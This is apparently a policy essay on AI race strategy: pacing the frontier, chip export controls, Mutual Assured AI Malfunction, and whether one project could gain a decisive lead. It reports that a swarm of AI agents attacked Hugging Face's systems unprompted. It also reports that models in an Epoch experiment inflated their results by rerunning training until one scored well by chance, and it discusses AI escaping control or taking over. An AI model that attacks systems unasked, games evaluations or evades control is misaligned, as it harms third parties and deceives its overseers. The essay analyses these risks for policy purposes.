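The Commission still treats AI as a long contest in its 2026 paper *Two Loops*. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, but the mission supplies scientists with AI tools and data and is not a race to AGI.

### Using a lead to buy time

A state that is ahead can keep going until it dominates its rivals, or it can give up some of its lead to go more slowly. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead for both purposes. He argued that a country two months ahead would have no room for caution, while one a year or two ahead could spend part of that time on safety at the most dangerous stage.

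Amodei has moved further towards the second use. In 2024 he wanted the democracies to build quickly, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls on them to slow down, for two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

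The essay proposes three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, so that others can check what they promise. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- The democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

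The first step depends on the company's consent, unless governments make it compulsory, as Amodei wants. The third would need China's consent, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose great benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also thinks that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. Because today's models do show them, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

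His November essay outlines a law to put this into practice. Among other things, the law would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of this waiting period. In the median forecasts, which are very uncertain, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

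Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He therefore shares Amodei's view of what to do if there is no agreement, and disagrees mainly about what to try first.

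*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects to the proposal, arguing that any slowdown helps the rival. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also objects, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race whose speed he wants to regulate. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it does not show that the pace is safe.

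### How much time a lead can buy

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a limit built into Amodei's plan. Without an agreement, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Most estimates of that lead are between seven and nine months, less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

The two figures may be closer than they look. A follower that learns by copying slows down when the leader does, which is why a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause in Gan's model. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that governments should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and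 distillation. If much of China's progress depends on those American sources, cutting them off would give the United States more time than the current gap in months suggests.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) measures the lead in compute instead of months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute allows more experiments at once, but research does not speed up in proportion. Parrack thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might make research 1.9 times faster, which would mean speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

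On these numbers, the United States could match China's pace and still have most of its chips free. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would then have 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China's remaining half unit.

The calculation treats American compute as a single stock, but competing companies own it, and Parrack accepts that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. Theft is a more serious problem. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or distil them, and wants companies to use the slower pace to improve their security.

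Bauschard doubts that "lead" means anything definite. One country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories, and neither fact shows which would win a war. He also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming, when discussing China, that AI will obey whichever state built it. The contradiction is only partial, since Amodei thinks a Chinese project could also lose control of its AI. But an AI that escaped from an American laboratory would be just as dangerous, so the case for staying ahead depends on using the time gained well.

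### How chip export controls work

Chip export controls are the main coercive tool now used to preserve the American lead. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It later added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processors fast enough to keep them running. A company that exports without a licence risks fines, prosecution and the loss of access to American goods.

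American law would not normally apply to a chip made in Taiwan. The Commerce Department uses the foreign direct product rule to extend its authority to goods that companies abroad make with American technology or equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. The Netherlands and Japan, where other essential toolmakers are based, have adopted their own controls, partly under American pressure. The policy therefore depends on the consent of a few allies, who are sometimes reluctant, but does not require China's consent.

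Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. Smugglers buy chips through firms in third countries. In 2024 analysts found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC then stopped shipments to another customer that seemed to have ordered the chip. Chinese companies could also rent chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, without importing anything.

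The United States has also made exceptions. After a summit with President Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, and in January 2026 his administration began reviewing applications case by case. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export control agency pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

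### The rules in December 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies that could not buy advanced semiconductors from renting access to them abroad. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, but only as the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.

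| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling H200 chips to approved customers in China | Licence needed, reviewed case by case |
| Supplying chips to a data centre anywhere that rents significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence needed, reviewed case by case |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer is American-headquartered and the seller reports the sale |
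| Making advanced chips for designers from restricted countries | Manufacturers must presume that the chips need a licence, and have fewer ways to show otherwise |

The rental rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by using a subsidiary in Singapore. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing future chip supplies. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

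Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At full speed, these chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, in about two weeks. Leading developers train on clusters more than a hundred times larger, so the rule restricts frontier training but permits much work that the treaty would ban.

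The threshold applies to each data centre or to a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could presumably rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected providers, though it would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

The rule also puts pressure on countries outside the contest. If a government tolerates evasion, the Bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tighten limits on that country's chip purchases. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced. The repeal removes the planned controls on exporting model weights as well.

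### How far the controls slow China

The controls have probably reduced the amount of compute in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Parrack's nine-to-one estimate fits this, but the controls do not explain the whole difference, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

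Their effect on the quality of China's best models is harder to see. China has stayed within months of the frontier with a ninth of the compute, helped by efficient engineering, open research and perhaps distillation. The shortage may matter more when many people want to use a model, or when AI systems do most of the research and each needs chips to run on. In the second case, the controls would slow China most during an intelligence explosion, which is when their supporters most want them to work. This prediction comes from models of AI research, and there is little direct evidence for it so far.

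The H200 sales partly test what happens when the United States relaxes its controls. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed more buyers but hardly any chips had arrived. China was also restricting imports. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences, as James (2026) describes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

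Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At roughly the 2025 price of an H100, that would be nearly 80,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, although it still had the US government's permission (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

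### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which then gains the revenue and experience to improve. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but events partly support his argument, because James reports that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026.

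Supporters reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. China's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 also suggests that renewed sales would not end the effort. Critics can answer that Beijing learned from the controls that depending on American suppliers was risky, and that a few months of licensed sales could hardly change that view. Neither side can settle the point, because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

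Controls on chip-making equipment may weaken the objection. Demand for Chinese chips helps Chinese factories only if they can make enough chips to meet it, and without the best lithography machines they produce fewer good chips at higher cost. Restricting both chips and equipment may therefore delay China for some years, even if it also strengthens China's resolve.

The value of such a delay depends largely on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within a few years, China may not have time to build a competitive chip industry first. If it takes 15 years, the United States may have helped to create a rival supply chain that it cannot influence. This would also make a later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer trace most advanced chips from a few known factories.

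The controls could also serve as a bargaining tool. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to win limits that bind both countries. This use of pressure conflicts with the aim of staying ahead. The threat can persuade China to sign only if China believes that signing will keep trade open, but a government that wants a lasting lead has reason to keep restricting chips whatever China agrees to.

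## Threatening sabotage to deter a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's rivals would not let it keep a lead in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data. They warn against plans like the Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended four months earlier. They argue that satellites could easily find such a project, missiles could destroy it, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They think China would not wait for it to succeed.

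China would have reason to act against an American superintelligence project, because the superintelligence could endanger China if the Americans lost control of it and dominate China if they kept control. The United States would face the same threat from a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state will disable any rival project that seeks AI dominance, and that states expecting this will not try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy.

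The threat applies only to some AI development, most clearly to what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. Whether a project has reached this stage depends on how much people still direct the work, which outsiders cannot easily tell.

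### From espionage to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Each step is more visible than the one before, and more likely to start a wider conflict:

- **Espionage:** intelligence services find out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
- **Covert sabotage:** the attacker secretly damages the work, so that the AI turns out worse than its makers expected.
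- **Open cyberattack:** the attacker disrupts the project in a way its owners cannot miss.
- **Physical strikes:** the attacker destroys data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- **Wider hostilities:** the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Every step is coercive, since the target agrees to none of them. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage. They say they are describing a standoff, as Cold War strategists described nuclear deterrence, and not advocating attacks. The early steps would need little new policy. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the idea six months later, point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake.

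Sabotage is less useful as a warning when it is secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because a developer that expects sabotage from someone has reason to hold back. They also suggest that a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. But a developer that mistakes an attack for an ordinary technical fault loses time without learning that anyone objects. A government that wants to warn a rival has to let it recognize the sabotage, and so gives up some of the safety of secrecy.

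### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". Elsewhere they say more cautiously that states are approaching it, or that it may soon exist. These statements are compatible if the first is about what states could do to each other and the others are about what states expect. Data centres can be vulnerable to sabotage even if no one has thought about it, but the threat deters only governments that believe in it.

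The evidence that data centres are vulnerable is fairly strong. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the project, or sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

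There is less evidence that governments feel deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect this to change as officials understand the danger. They say most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. AI has also advanced quickly in 2026, so if any government has been sabotaging its rivals, it has not slowed them much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM is circular because it works only if the main governments already believe in it.

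American policy might even weaken MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems, recommends a national deterrence strategy and calls the lack of one "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The strategy would aim to deter theft and sabotage of American AI by threatening responses such as sanctions. This is reasonable protection against spies and criminals. However, if the threat also deterred rival states from sabotage, American developers would have less reason to fear it, and MAIM would restrain them less.

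### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that keeping the standoff stable will take deliberate effort. They draw a comparison with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could block retaliation might have been tempted to strike first, so both were safer if both stayed vulnerable. For AI, the equivalent would be an understanding that nobody will build data centres that rivals cannot sabotage. Without that understanding, even a rumour of such a project could frighten a rival into acting.

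A government could take some of the other steps alone. It could announce which activities it would respond to and how, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It could improve its ability to disrupt projects by cyberattack, so that missiles are not its only option. It could also put large data centres far from cities, to spare civilians if anyone attacked them.

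Without inspections, a state that feared a secret project might sabotage data centres that only run everyday AI services. But inspections need the other side's consent, and human inspectors might learn secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could instead examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to agreed limits. They also propose off-switches that several countries control together. Because a state can carry out espionage and sabotage alone, MAIM could begin with those and add inspections and joint off-switches as countries agreed to them.

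This approach conflicts with the attempt to stay ahead described in the last section. Aschenbrenner and Parrack both want American laboratories to be secure against Chinese espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues think security against a superpower is implausible. In their view, pursuing it would take years, alarm China by hiding what the laboratories were doing, and drive out Chinese researchers, who they say make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They would protect the models against terrorists and accept that the Chinese government might get in. The United States cannot fully follow both recommendations, because MAIM works better when rivals can see into each other's laboratories.

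### Non-proliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is one part of a three-part strategy. It would not work against a terrorist group, which may have no data centre to lose and may not care about the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add non-proliferation, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track where each one is. Chips could also detect which country they are in and switch off if smuggled out. Companies would guard their model weights, check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous abilities, and not publish models with expert knowledge of virology.

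Non-proliferation is coercive towards the groups it excludes, but the great powers could cooperate on it out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons because neither wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will guard its AI chips for a similar reason. American export controls, by contrast, mainly target China itself.

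The third part, competitiveness, lets states pursue power without trying to build superintelligence. They would compete over how many chips they can make, how well they use AI in their economies and armed forces, and how many drones they can build. For the United States and its allies, the most urgent task is to build chip factories outside Taiwan, because a Chinese invasion could cut off their supply of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues say many analysts put the chance of an invasion within a decade at ten per cent or more.

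Competitiveness may work against deterrence. A country could use the chips it buys for its economy to start an intelligence recursion, so a state that expands its ordinary AI services can also make a faster bid for dominance.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The rival's cities and its survival as a state | The rival's AI project, and other things only as a last resort |
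| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it must observe | That an attack has happened, and who launched it | How close the rival is to automating AI research |
| What survives the response | Very little of either society | The rival's people, armed forces and nuclear weapons, and most of what it knows about AI |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs in structure from nuclear deterrence. They see a closer parallel in the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which also aims to act before the other side is ready. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by whether a state could retaliate after an attack. A secure second strike matters in nuclear deterrence because the threat is to retaliate after being attacked, whereas a saboteur only has to act before the rival is ready.

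Acting in time requires much better information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the problem that a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other from outside, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threshold for sabotage need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. This answers the complaint that the threat is vague, but it does not help a government that cannot tell how far its rival has got. The cyberattack case differs because the victim at least knows that its infrastructure has failed.

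The threat is also much milder than a nuclear one. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues object that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose dominance is worth 100 points, the project costs 10, and staying out is worth nothing. If sabotage destroys only the project, the threat deters a state only when the sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. If successful sabotage also takes away 50 points, a chance above 60 per cent is enough.

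Hendrycks and Khoja give a similar answer. They expect that a state that persisted would face growing pressure and have to spend heavily on protecting its project. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good grounds for harsher measures. They think no state that expected all this would go ahead. But the harsher measures are also the most likely to start a war.

A state can try again after an attack because so much survives it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI development but not halt it permanently, because sabotaging large projects does not stop algorithms and chips from improving. Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades, but Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only for some years, until states have something more reliable.

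Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether those years would make AI safer. Researchers would have more time to work on alignment, but governments in a standoff might train their AI systems to police and outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, which could teach those systems to seek power. Governments would probably train AI to favour their own side anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to this danger.

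### How threats could lead to agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. If each could disable the other's projects, neither would have to rely on the other's good faith. A state that wanted to use advanced AI in peace would also have a reason to admit inspectors, since showing that a data centre was harmless would make an attack on it less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states will be slow to accept inspection without some such pressure.

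Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually. If AI made countries richer and relations improved, states could jointly start a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, after agreeing how to share the benefits. The researchers would want the risk of losing control to be close to three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that governments in a race might accept a risk of ten per cent or more.

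Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position but have less confidence in the threats. They consider international cooperation essential and think deterrence might gain time for it, especially if a catastrophe or a decisive lead seemed close. They are unsure whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to cause nuclear war. They think agreed inspections and penalties would be unlikely to increase that risk and might lower it by building trust.

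Joint control of the hardware would make the threat of sabotage part of the agreement. In their notes on withdrawal from the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. Alternatively, new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their approval. Each country would consent in advance, and no missile strike would be needed. But a government that could use a switch alone could threaten another country's economy over an unrelated dispute, while requiring consensus would protect the offender, as it does in the draft treaty.

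It is debatable how far such an agreement would rest on consent. *Coercive Cooperation* defends pressure used to overcome obstacles to mutual benefit, such as institutional inertia, but not to extract concessions. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence, and that the coercion comes from the state seeking dominance. Self-defence may justify the threat, but the threatened state has still not agreed to it. This could matter in law, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by threatening force in violation of the United Nations Charter.

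An agreement between the United States and China might also not be enough. Under MAIM's logic, any capable state that feels threatened may disable a project, including one that the two countries run or supervise together. Russia, for instance, could fear a joint American and Chinese superintelligence as much as an American one. The two governments would have to offer such states enough access or protection to make sabotage unattractive, or deter them from attempting it.

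## Could one project or a few states gain a decisive lead?

People who want to stay ahead and people who would sabotage whoever is ahead both assume that the first superintelligence could give its owner a decisive lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it a "decisive strategic advantage".

Bostrom thought such a lead would depend on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In the past technology races he examined, the leader was usually ahead by a few months to a few years. If the transition took days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible. The forecast behind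 Plan A, in which AI normally needs about two months to get from the level of top human experts to superintelligence, is near the fast end of that last range.

A fast transition is not enough by itself. The argument for a decisive lead has five steps:

1. AI makes AI research much faster.
2. The leader pulls away from its rivals.
3. The leader turns better AI into military or economic power.
4. Its rivals cannot stop it, catch up with it or deter it.
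5. The leader controls the AI it has built.

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent.

### Does AI make AI research faster?

An AI that writes code ten times faster than a person speeds up research by less than that, because researchers also choose problems, wait for experiments and judge the results. If AI does half of the work ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. The figure rises to 5.3 if AI does 90 per cent of the work, and to just over nine if it does 99 per cent.

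AI companies seem to be in this position now. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. According to figures from the report given in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

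The term "recursive self-improvement" has more than one meaning. In November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called it a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, by which he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic uses "full" recursive self-improvement for an AI that designs its own successor without human help, and according to The Decoder it said in June that nobody had achieved this yet. AI can contribute a great deal to research without making the whole process much faster, particularly if each advance is harder to find than the last.

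The most direct test so far of whether AI can make a discovery in AI research by itself is an Epoch AI experiment, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The researchers chose a recent training method, developed by humans, that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access, and asked it to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method also made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

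Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their records contain acknowledgements that this would inflate the results. A laboratory that has to check every result saves less time by using AI. Newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, did better but still did not match it, so carrying out the idea was difficult as well as having it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

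Public records of research progress also provide evidence. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the pace of discovery in several fields. By August, discoveries in mathematics and of software vulnerabilities had clearly sped up, but improvements in algorithms had not. AI had contributed to the records in two well-known contests to train small AI models quickly, yet progress in them had not noticeably sped up. METR found this puzzling, since researchers had reported in January that a simple model could beat the best known results on five optimisation problems at trivial cost.

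Other evidence suggests that people's share of the work is shrinking. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model from a rather vague instruction. Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all the models in that family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

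Experts interpret such facts in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see AI as one more software tool. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues the sceptical side. The evidence up to October 2026 fits a modest speed-up better than a tenfold one. But if the last few tasks that people do limit the speed-up, it could rise sharply soon after a period of little apparent change.

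### How far could the leader pull away?

Suppose two projects are six months apart, and the leader reaches the point where AI makes its research ten times faster. When the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If both continue at the same speed, the follower stays six months behind, but each month now brings as much progress as ten did before. The current American lead over China, roughly seven to nine months, would equal about six to seven and a half years of progress at the old pace.

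This example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that nothing slows the leader down. The table shows how much of the five-year gap remains under other assumptions.

| What happens during the first six months | Gap afterwards, in progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| The follower works alone | 5 years |
| The follower works alone, but AI can speed up only 90 per cent of the leader's research | 2.6 years |
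| The follower imitates the leader and so advances five times faster than before | 1 year |
| The follower steals the leader's models and methods after four months and needs a month to get them running | 10 months |

Imitation has such a large effect because the follower reaches the fast period after five weeks instead of six months. A leader could limit imitation by publishing nothing and keeping its best models for its own use. But it would lose the income from selling those models, which a government could replace but a company might find harder to do without.

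Theft closes the gap in software but not in hardware. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times faster. In a year, the Americans would do ten years of research, while a Chinese thief with an exact copy of their research system would do about 5.3. After six months the gap would again be more than two years of research, unless the thief stole the new work too. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. For that to happen, spies would need continuous access.

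A single company would find it harder than a country to build a large lead. Several American companies are close to the frontier, and they hire each other's staff. Under the same assumptions, a one-month lead over the next firm would become only ten months of progress. The US government could create a larger lead by merging the companies' work, as supporters of a national project propose, but reorganising them would probably take some months, during which Chinese laboratories would keep working.

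### From better AI to power

A five-year lead in AI research would give the leader less than a five-year lead in weapons, because weapons must also be tested and produced. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, four for design and six for testing and production. If AI makes design ten times faster but testing and production still take six years, the weapon arrives after 6.4 years. Robots and better simulations might shorten testing and production too, but the leader would first have to build the robots.

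Economic power takes time for similar reasons. A country must build power stations, retrain staff and change its laws before cheap intelligence makes it much richer. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by developing it first. A follower that uses slightly worse AI in many more factories might then do better than the leader.

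They think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power in a sudden leap and could undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could build their own systems and keep up. A state that pulled away slowly would also give its rivals plenty of warning to intervene before its advantage was complete.

Cyberattack is the main exception to the objection about building time, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A superintelligence might break into an enemy's communications, power grid and military networks within days, using computers its owner already had. This would be a sudden leap of the kind Katzke and Futerman have in mind. The attack would be decisive only if the attacker could be sure that the enemy's nuclear forces would not respond.

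### Could a nuclear power still retaliate?

China and Russia protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by keeping many of their nuclear weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find and destroy these weapons, or run a missile defence that intercepts every missile. For example, an AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, more than a human analyst could follow at once.

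In a 2025 RAND essay, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, the political scientist James Fearon replied to such claims by arguing that states could protect their second strike with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A navy could, for instance, send out decoys that sound like submarines, jam enemy sensors or keep its submarines in waters it controls. Against missile defences, a state can build more missiles and equip them with decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so an interceptor cannot tell them apart by how they move.

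A rival launching nuclear warheads needs far less success than a leader trying to stop them. If the rival fires 100 warheads and the leader's defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, five will get through on average. For even odds of stopping all 100, the chance of stopping each one must be 99.3 per cent. The leader would also have to rely on this system without testing it against a real attack, and a mistake could lead to the loss of several cities.

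Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They mention a comparison between people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence in either answer. Some physical limits would bind any intelligence. Sea water absorbs light and radio waves, for example, which is why navies hunt submarines mainly by sound.

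A rival a few years behind could also use AI to design decoys and find weaknesses in its own command network, and its task of defending would be easier than the leader's task of attacking. The danger is greatest if the leader advances so fast that the follower has no time to change what it has already built.

Given what we know now, Fearon's side of this dispute looks stronger about an all-out attack on a large nuclear power, but weaker about other kinds of pressure. A state can deter invasion with nuclear weapons, but it cannot credibly threaten nuclear war each time it loses a market, an ally or a computer network. The leader might therefore dominate world affairs without being able to disarm its rivals. However, even a nuclear monopoly did not let the United States impose its will on the Soviet Union.

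### How a few states could hold a lead together

A small group of states could get ahead by slowing everyone else down. No single country makes advanced AI chips from start to finish. The supply chain needs American designers, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, factories in Taiwan, and South Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory. If those five governments agreed on whom to supply, a country they excluded would have to rebuild the whole chain by itself.

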